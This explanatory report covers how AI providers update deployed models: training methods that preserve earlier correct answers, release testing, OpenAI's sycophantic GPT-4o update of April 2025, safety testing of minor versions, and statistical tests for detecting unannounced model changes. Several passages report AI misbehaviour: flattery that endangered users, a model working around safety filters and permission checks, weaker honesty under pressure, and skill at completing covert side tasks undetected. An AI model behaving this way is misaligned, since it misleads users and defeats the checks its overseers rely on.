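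Commercial updates also combine many changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. Its staff often tested many small training adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it. Testing adjustments separately can't reveal how they interact. Ten adjustments make 45 possible pairs, and developers are unlikely to train a model for each pair.

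### Keeping the old model's successes

Researchers have tried to train each new version of a model to keep getting right what the previous version got right. They tested the main methods, which date from 2020 to 2024, on models that are tiny by today's standards.

Yan and colleagues measured negative flips, which are inputs the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and proposed "positive-congruent training" to reduce them. They first tried the obvious method, giving extra weight in training to images the old network had classified correctly. This reduced negative flips only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and increased them from 7.77% to 11.07% on a set of animal and plant photographs.

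Their better method, focal distillation, trains the new network to imitate the old one, and to do so more closely where the old one was right. For each training image $i$, it adds this penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$(\alpha + \beta c_i) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of raw scores a network gives to the possible labels, and $c_i$ is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$, the same departure from the old scores is penalized six times as heavily on an image the old network got right as on one it got wrong. The table shows ImageNet results for two networks of the same design, where the old network was wrong on 30.24% of images.

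| How the new network learned | Negative flips | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Extra weight on images the old network got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Imitating the old network only on those images | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| Imitating it equally on all images | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the flips and raised the error rate by only 0.18 points. But the new network in this update was no better than the old one, so there was no improvement to lose. When Yan and colleagues moved to a larger network, ordinary training reduced the error rate by 4.4 points. Focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% but lost 0.7 points of that improvement, about a sixth.

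Focal distillation raised the error rate much more when the new network was both larger and trained on more data. It prevented about 1.1 points of negative flips but added 4.1 points to the error rate, losing about a third of the improvement in accuracy. A provider would need a strong reason to accept that. Yan and colleagues got even fewer negative flips by averaging the outputs of 16 networks, but running 16 networks for every request is too expensive for a large service.

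#### Mixing old and new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, found a cheaper method for text classifiers. They continued training the old model on a larger dataset, then mixed the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

If one weight is 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives 0.5. A larger $\alpha$ preserves more of the old model's behaviour but eventually loses the improvement. The developer can try different values after training, and the mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original.

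On requests to a voice assistant, ordinary retraining with 50% more data raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.4% but caused negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, on 3.3% of items. Mixing the new model with the old one gave the same accuracy and reduced negative flips to 1.4%. Part of this reduction came from starting training with the old model instead of the original pre-trained one, which lowered flips to 2.8% before any mixing. Averaging 16 separately trained new models and mixing the result with the old one lowered flips to 0.7%, but required 16 times as much training.

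The method sometimes reduced accuracy. For banking questions, mixing cut flips from 3.0% to 0.8% but lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 85.5%. It also didn't help when an update added a fourth topic to a news classifier. The old model had never learned that topic, so mixing in its weights made the new model worse at recognising it.

Mixing also works only if the two sets of weights are close enough. Schumann and colleagues found that a model retrained from the original pre-trained network was three times as far from the old version as a model that continued training from the old version, and that mixes of the retrained model and the old version performed badly. This could be a problem for a provider that restarts post-training from the base model for each release.

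#### Learning from both versions

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models that write answers. It covers the case where developers take a base model and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for a task such as summarising conversations. When the base model changes, the developers have to train a new adapter, and the updated model then fails in some cases that the old one handled correctly.

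MUSCLE starts with the new adapter and trains it further, using both versions as teachers. If the adapter's most likely next token is correct, training pulls its predictions towards those of the new model. If the token is wrong, training pulls them towards the old model's. The objective averages this over the $n$ tokens of the training text:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[m_i\,\text{KL}(\text{old}_i \,\|\, \text{adapter}_i) + (1-m_i)\,\text{KL}(\text{new}_i \,\|\, \text{adapter}_i)\right].$$

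KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and $m_i$ is 1 where the adapter is wrong and 0 where it is right. Echterhoff and colleagues tested the method on several models, including Meta's Llama models and Microsoft's small Phi models. Each cell compares an ordinary new adapter with one trained with MUSCLE.

| Update | Test | Negative flips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
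| Llama 1 → 2 | GSM8K | 8.5% → 7.6% | 33.1% → 36.7% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2 | GSM8K | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
| Phi 1 → 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

The main result is a 40% reduction in negative flips for Llama on HellaSwag. About half of that comes from the updated model's higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to fail where the old one succeeded. Yan and colleagues' ratio of actual to expected flips, which corrects for this, falls from about 52% to 41%, a reduction of roughly a fifth.

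The worst result came from using a weak predecessor as a teacher. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the GSM8K problems, so it had almost no correct answers to preserve, and learning from it lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy by three points. MUSCLE also relies on both versions dividing text into the same tokens. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test it on updates that change how text is divided, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

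#### Protecting answers during preference training

FlipGuard intervenes only when preference training seems to be making an answer worse. With PPO, it compares the scores of the answers that the model gives before and during this training. With DPO, it checks whether the better answer in a pair has become noticeably less likely. If either check finds a decline, FlipGuard adds a second term to the normal training objective:

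$$L_{\text{FlipGuard}} = L_{\text{preference}} - \gamma\, d \log \pi_{\text{new}}(y).$$

The switch $d$ is 1 after a decline and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is the answer to protect. Zhu and colleagues mostly set $\gamma$ to 0.01, because a large value would overwhelm the preference training.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the DPO-trained model's replies worse than the earlier model's in 39.9% of cases. FlipGuard reduced this to 31.9% and raised the share judged better from 35.4% to 45.9%. DPO alone lowered the GSM8K score from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard the score was 24.7%, still far below the original. FlipGuard hardly changed the drop in the MMLU score.

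On a set of varied conversations, FlipGuard improved writing and programming but lowered the reasoning score. On another dataset, GPT-4 Turbo judged fewer replies to be improvements with FlipGuard than without it (44.1% against 50.0%), while Llama 3 70B judged more to be improvements (51.6% against 46.6%). Because the two judges disagreed, it is hard to know whether FlipGuard made that model worse.

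FlipGuard also compares the updated model with the version from just before preference training, which may never have been released. To protect what users already have, a provider would need to compare it with the previous release instead.

#### Whether providers use these methods

Researchers at Amazon worked on the first two methods and researchers at Apple worked on MUSCLE, but the papers report experiments, not use in a product. OpenAI mentions none of the four methods in its account of how it updates GPT-4o, and neither does Anthropic in its short description of how it trained Claude Fable 5.1. Both accounts are general enough that the companies could still be using something similar.

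Providers have reported less selective techniques. DeepSeek, for example, penalized a model for drifting from a reference model, whether the reference was right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues also mention a 2022 method from OpenAI's work on teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions, which mixed some pre-training data into the later training to keep scores on public tests from falling. That method protects general abilities but does not specifically protect individual answers that the previous release got right.

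### Testing a candidate and trying it on users

A provider still has to find out what the training changed. In spring 2025, OpenAI put candidate updates for ChatGPT through several checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, conversation and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called a "vibe check". Safety tests mainly measured whether the model would help a malicious user and how it answered questions on topics such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, the company also tested for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

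A bad result on the main safety tests could stop a release. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confidently stating false things) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test of a candidate that did well, giving the new version to a small number of users while others kept the old one. It compared the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product.

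Small trials easily miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it, and a trial of 3,000 still has a 5% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had only one conversation a week, that fault would affect half a million of them.

In a staged release, a provider gives the new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and increases the share in steps. At each step more people can find faults, while most users still have the old version. The provider has to decide beforehand which results would stop the release, because it is tempting to explain away a bad sign once a launch is under way.

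Providers can also release an update to their own staff first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published with the release, reports that in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored during internal use, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 completions for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, so staff who use a model heavily can find problems that a short test would miss.

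Anthropic also stages access by customer. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, the public version, has additional filters for biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

### The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's process failed in April 2025, when the company released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger users' mental health.

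#### What OpenAI added to training

OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to try it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

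OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose it gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback counts a quarter as much as the main signal, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.925 to 0.825. If feedback counts three-quarters as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.275 to 1.175, and training favors flattery instead.

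OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Days later, in a longer account on 2 May, it described the feedback signal as one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" together. It called this an early assessment. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish results from retraining the model without each change, which would be the direct way to find the cause of the sycophancy.

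#### Why the tests missed it

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

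Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. But no release test measured whether the new model followed that section.

A fairly simple test for sycophancy is to ask the model to assess the same business plan twice, once neutrally and once as a user who is clearly proud of it, and count how often the proud user gets a more favorable verdict. Running the test on the old version too would show whether the update made the problem worse.

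The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. If a model learns in training to flatter people for approval, the flattery will probably look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the doubts of a few experienced people. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". The doubts were a good reason to delay the launch for a few days and write a test for what the experts had noticed. Still, the decision is easier to criticise now than it was then, and a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly odd to someone would release very little.

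#### How the rollback went

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. It spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

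The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would get it back later that day. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release.

Most of the monitoring took place after every user had the update. If OpenAI had stopped at 5% of users over the weekend, the other 95% would not have been affected, but OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise the problem because fewer people would have complained.

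The change to the system prompt also complicates an outside attempt to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator reported extracting the system prompt used with the update and comparing it with the one used after the rollback, which Fortune described as a way to identify what could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday as an emergency fix, so the two versions would probably differ even if training had caused the whole problem.

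The emergency fix was still useful because a provider can change a system prompt within hours, while a rollback means moving a huge number of conversations to different weights. A rollback is possible only if the provider has kept the old version ready to run, with enough chips to serve everyone.

#### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, and to act on indirect measurements or expert judgment even when an A/B test looked good. The second promise is the most important change, because under the old rules OpenAI had released the update on the basis of favourable numbers despite testers' doubts.

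OpenAI also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. For some updates, it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try a model and give direct feedback before launch. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, while a thumbs-down records only that a user disliked a response. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

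These measures would probably catch the same fault again, but they offer less protection against faults nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI acknowledged this when it wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything". For untested faults, a slow release and a fast rollback matter more than another automated test.

### When a minor version needs new safety tests

A small update can change a model's behaviour a lot while leaving its dangerous capabilities almost unchanged. The GPT-4o update, for example, harmed users even though it didn't make the model noticeably more capable of helping someone build a weapon. Safety tests for dangerous capabilities are easy to confuse with behavioural tests. The former check what a model could help a determined person do, while behavioural tests check how it treats ordinary users, follows instructions and responds to harmful requests.

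Anthropic publishes a system card with every model release. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also publishes occasional risk reports that cover all its deployed models together. Anthropic introduced this approach in February with version 3.0 of the policy, and the policy reached version 3.4 in July. Each new system card has to explain whether the model changes the assessment in the latest risk report.

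Anthropic does not run every test on every version. For a model that doesn't advance the frontier, it may skip expensive studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold if the protections for models above that threshold are already in place.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a summer 2026 upgrade to Opus 4.8, used Claude Fable 5 as its reference point. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend). The comparison saves work, but it depends on the earlier assessment being right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, another upgrade from that summer, reports that the model didn't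 advance the company's capability frontier either. Anthropic still rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though very low.

OpenAI's rule depends more on whether a model counts as a frontier model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. When OpenAI updated the framework, it promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

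OpenAI sometimes applies the framework before a release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra four weeks later.

Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google has since revised the framework, but under the original schedule, the three Gemini Flash versions released between 21 July and 2 September 2026 could all have fallen between two rounds of testing, unless effective compute had grown sixfold.

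A schedule is efficient for capabilities that grow gradually, but it suits behaviour poorly, because behaviour can change in a single round of post-training. A rule that depends on what counts as a frontier model has a similar weakness. The April 2025 update, for example, caused harm without a large advance in capability.

#### What changed between Claude 5 and 5.1

The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much a model can change in a 0.1 version update. Anthropic released the model twelve weeks after Fable 5.

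| Area | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity ability | Equal to or better than Mythos 5 |
| Single harmful requests | Undesirable replies somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Harmful requests over a long conversation | About the same as Mythos 5 |
| Misaligned behaviour in an automated audit | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 |
| Honesty under pressure | Worse than recent Claude models |
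| Factual questions without web search | More right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5, because it declined to answer less often |
| Covert side tasks | Among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing them undetected |

Someone who relied on the tests of Mythos 5 would have missed several of these changes, including the drop in honesty. Because tests showed the model was better at cybersecurity, Anthropic set its filters for Fable 5.1 cautiously and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. The company reports fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but the filters still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

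New tests made less difference for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as able to give meaningful help with known weapons, so it applied the corresponding protections to Mythos 5.1 even though it wasn't certain the model could give such help. Biology experts who had tested both versions rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or lower than Mythos 5.

Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. New information can therefore make a safety assessment outdated even if the model's weights haven't changed.

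Readers of a system card also need to check which model the company tested. In one passage of the 5.1 card, Anthropic says it ran all the risk evaluations in that section on the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it explains that several biology scores come from an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Using that version makes sense because refusals could hide what the model can do, but those scores can't show how the released model behaves.

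For most minor versions, a sensible minimum is to repeat all the automated behavioural tests and a quick set of capability tests. The provider can reserve expert trials for versions that do unexpectedly well on the quick tests, or that it plans to release with weaker protections or new tools. The behavioural tests should cover sycophancy, honesty, refusals and false reports of finished work.

The provider should also rerun the old version whenever it changes a test. Anthropic updated the software for a virology test before releasing Mythos 5.1. With the new software, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 with the old software, so using that earlier score could have made the new model look slightly better than the old one.

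## Detecting a change nobody announced

In April 2024, users were complaining that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software, and that the company could not see "anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Seventeen months later, Anthropic reported that three faults in its serving stack had degraded Claude's answers for weeks.

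When a provider changes a model but keeps its name, customers have only the replies as evidence, because they can't inspect the provider's servers. Replies vary even when the model hasn't changed, so one strange answer proves very little. The customer has to show that the distribution of replies has changed.

Researchers have published three tests for unannounced model changes since 2024. In each, the tester saves some replies as a reference, collects more later, and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance. Model Equality Testing uses full answers, log probability tracking uses the probabilities the model assigns for a single token, and B3IT uses single-token replies to chosen prompts.

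### Comparing full answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, typically used 25 prompts and ten answers to each, at temperature 1. To check an endpoint for changes over time, the tester collects one such sample now and another later, and then takes four steps:

1. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same character.
2. Average these counts over pairs within the old sample, pairs within the new sample, and pairs made of one old and one new answer.
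3. Calculate the gap $D$ from the three averages:

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{old, old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old, new}}.$$

4. Mix the old and new answers, deal them into two random groups, and recalculate $D$. After many repetitions, the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

If nothing has changed, a new answer resembles the old answers about as much as it resembles the other new ones, so $D$ is close to zero. Suppose the old answers to a prompt are "cold", "cold" and "cool", and the new ones are "warm", "warm" and "cool". The averages are 2.67, 1.33 and 0.89, which gives a gap of 2.22. A gap this large could easily arise by chance, because four of the ten ways to split the six answers into two groups of three give a gap of 2.22 or more. The p-value is 0.4, so the tester needs more answers.

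In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. The changes included quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits) and watermarking, which slightly biases the choice of words so the text can be identified later. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, but its success rate was 76% between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same weights.

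In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit copy. Eleven of the 31 did, including all of Perplexity's. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that could alter the answers. One was Together, which passed every test. Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded Together, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper.

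*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three unofficial resellers of well-known models. The GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini sold by one reseller answered mathematics and science questions differently from OpenAI's own versions. A second method, which identifies models from their replies to particular questions, supported this result. The study warns that passing the test does not prove a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the prompts the tester sends.

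### Tracking the scores of one token

Each round of full answers takes 25 requests and over 1,000 tokens of output, so repeating it every hour uses many tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They look at the log probabilities, the scores the endpoint returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, and ignore which token comes back.

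These scores fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so a tester can't simply check whether they are equal. The method averages each token's score over the old replies and over the new ones, then takes the mean difference across all $n$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|.$$

If the scores of three tokens change from −0.20 to −0.26, from −2.10 to −2.00 and from −3.50 to −3.58, the differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08, and $S$ is 0.08. When a token is missing from one reply's list, the method gives it the lowest score on that list. Shuffling the old and new replies then yields a p-value, as in Model Equality Testing.

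Scores contain far more information than the tokens themselves. In the example, the first token's probability falls from about 82% to 77%. Detecting that drop reliably from the tokens alone would take roughly 1,000 replies before and after the change, but it may take only ten with the scores.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or deleting some weights. They then scored how well each method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones, using AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670. A simpler test that repeats 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the accuracy on each scored 0.878. The uncertainty ranges of log probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so price is the stronger argument for tracking. At GPT-4.1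 prices, hourly log probability tracking costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra test.

The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, and one reply isn't enough to tell whether the model has changed. On live endpoints, the researchers compared each set of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it, so a change could take about a day to show clearly. A gradual rollout would be harder to detect this way, because if a provider moved customers to a new version over two weeks, each day's replies would differ only a little from the previous day's. A tester can guard against this by also comparing each day's replies with a fixed set from the start of testing.

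#### Results from 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months in 2025. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because the researchers tracked more of them, but their rate of change was also higher. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models and the others served open ones, the open models had about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year and the closed ones about 0.3. An open model's published weights don't change, so the causes were probably differences in the serving stack or the substitution of another version. A customer who chooses an open model for its stability may not get that stability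 when buying access from a hosting company.

The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no detected changes. At the average rate across all providers, they would have had about six. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI kept those models stable during the study, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

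### Finding prompts with two tied answers

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking) for the rest. The method needs only the first token of each reply, but the tester has to find "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

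Such prompts are useful because of how temperature works. The software divides each token's raw score by the temperature $\tau$ before converting the scores to probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by $d$, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\tau}}.$$

Suppose a tiny update raises the first token's score by 0.01.

| Prompt | Temperature | First token before | First token after |
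|---|---|---|---|
| Tied ($d = 0$) | 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| Tied ($d = 0$) | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
| Clear leader ($d = 2$) | 1 | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Clear leader ($d = 2$) | 0.001 | 100% | 100% |

At a low temperature, the update turns an even split into an almost constant reply, while a prompt with a clear leader gives the same token before and after. Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a small change to the weights in direction $h$, the strength of the signal relative to the noise is

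$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{\top} J^{\top} \Sigma\, J h,$$

where $J$ describes how the raw scores respond to the weights and $\Sigma$ describes how much the output token varies. As the temperature approaches zero, $1/\tau^2$ grows without limit. If one token leads, $\Sigma$ shrinks even faster and the signal vanishes. If two are tied, $\Sigma$ stays above zero and the signal becomes infinitely strong for almost any change to the weights.

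Exact ties between the most likely next tokens are common enough to find by trial and error, because real systems round their numbers and vary a little from run to run. With perfect arithmetic, ties would practically never occur. The tester sends hundreds or thousands of one-token prompts, each three times at temperature 0, and keeps those that produce more than one reply, called border inputs. The search misses some, since an evenly split prompt gives the same reply all three times a quarter of the time. Chauvin and colleagues calculated that trying each prompt three times still finds border inputs with the fewest requests, unless they make up more than three-quarters of all prompts.

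The tester then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes three replies per prompt, or 15 requests. In the simplest version of the test, any token that appears in only one of the two samples counts as a change. With only three replies, an evenly split prompt has a one in four chance of producing just one of its two tokens, so with five such prompts the rule would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks.

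The experiments therefore used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. For an evenly split prompt, two replies of one kind and one of the other give a distance of 0.17, and three identical replies give 0.5. After an update that breaks the tie, the distance is 0.5 every time. The tester averages the distance over the five prompts, and without a change that average would reach 0.5 only about once in 1,000 checks.

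On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale as before, for $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, run at temperature 0 to make it more sensitive, scored 0.61 on that budget and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT costs about the same per request as log probability tracking, but its yearly cost is much higher because it sends 15 requests every hour instead of one.

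#### Results from live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints. They had earlier monitored only 53 endpoints for changes, taken from a separate list, checking each once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days.

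Eight endpoints met that standard, and one has a documented explanation. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one. Together had recorded the switch in its public changelog, which confirms that B3IT was correct but also means that customers could have learned of the change there. Two other cases involved DeepSeek's V3-0324 at other hosts, shortly after Together had redirected that model to V3.1. The researchers suspect that those hosts made a similar switch.

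### What a detected change can't tell the customer

All three tests detect a difference in output but do not identify its cause. New weights, coarser rounding, an edited system prompt and different chips can all change the same measurements. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimizing the serving stack, and said the weights were unchanged. A sensitive test might well have detected a difference, although the only change for customers was faster responses.

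The tests also don't show whether quality fell. Gao and colleagues compared the gap they measured with differences in accuracy on programming problems and found a moderate link ($R^2 = 0.39$). On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not. They think this was a superficial change to how the software splits text into tokens, which would make no difference to most users.

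The cheap tests can also miss changes that matter. A provider might shorten answers by making the model more likely to stop, which may not affect the first token. A dishonest provider could also recognise a customer who sends "x" every hour and keep the old model running for those requests. Such deception is probably rare, since discovery would embarrass the provider, but the possibility is a reason to include ordinary prompts in any long-term check.

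### What the causes turned out to be

Providers' own accounts show that the causes vary. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. In one, the system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. In another, a configuration error on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer could contain Thai characters. The third was a compiler bug that interfered with how servers selected the most likely tokens.

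Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public record of the incident, reports that the routing fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. At its peak, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

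Log probability tracking might not have caught this fault. At the peak, about four of a day's 24 replies would have come from the wrong servers, so the daily average would have moved only a sixth as much as if every server had changed. Before the peak, it would have moved even less. These tests are best at finding changes that apply to every request.

Anthropic has said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The tests cannot confirm or refute this, because they don't measure intent.

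#### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different kind of problem. In March and April 2026, the company made three changes to the software around its models, mainly in its programming tool Claude Code.

| Start | Change | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster replies, but users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
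| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared after an hour of inactivity | A bug kept clearing it on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April |
| 16 April | System prompt limited the length of messages | Coding quality fell; one test showed a 3% drop | 20 April |

The API, which developers' own programs use, was unaffected, so a customer could have run all three tests on it correctly and found nothing while colleagues using Claude Code were right to complain. The lower effort setting was also a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic explained in the product. Many users kept the new default but disliked the results.

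Anthropic had trouble finding the causes too. Its staff began investigating in early March but at first did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the product or in their evaluations. The bug that cleared old reasoning occurred only in sessions left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. It passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The bug also made the software resend text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast. An unexplained rise in token use can therefore be an early sign of a fault.

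Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the problems. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes more gradually if they might reduce the model's intelligence.

#### Faults in image handling

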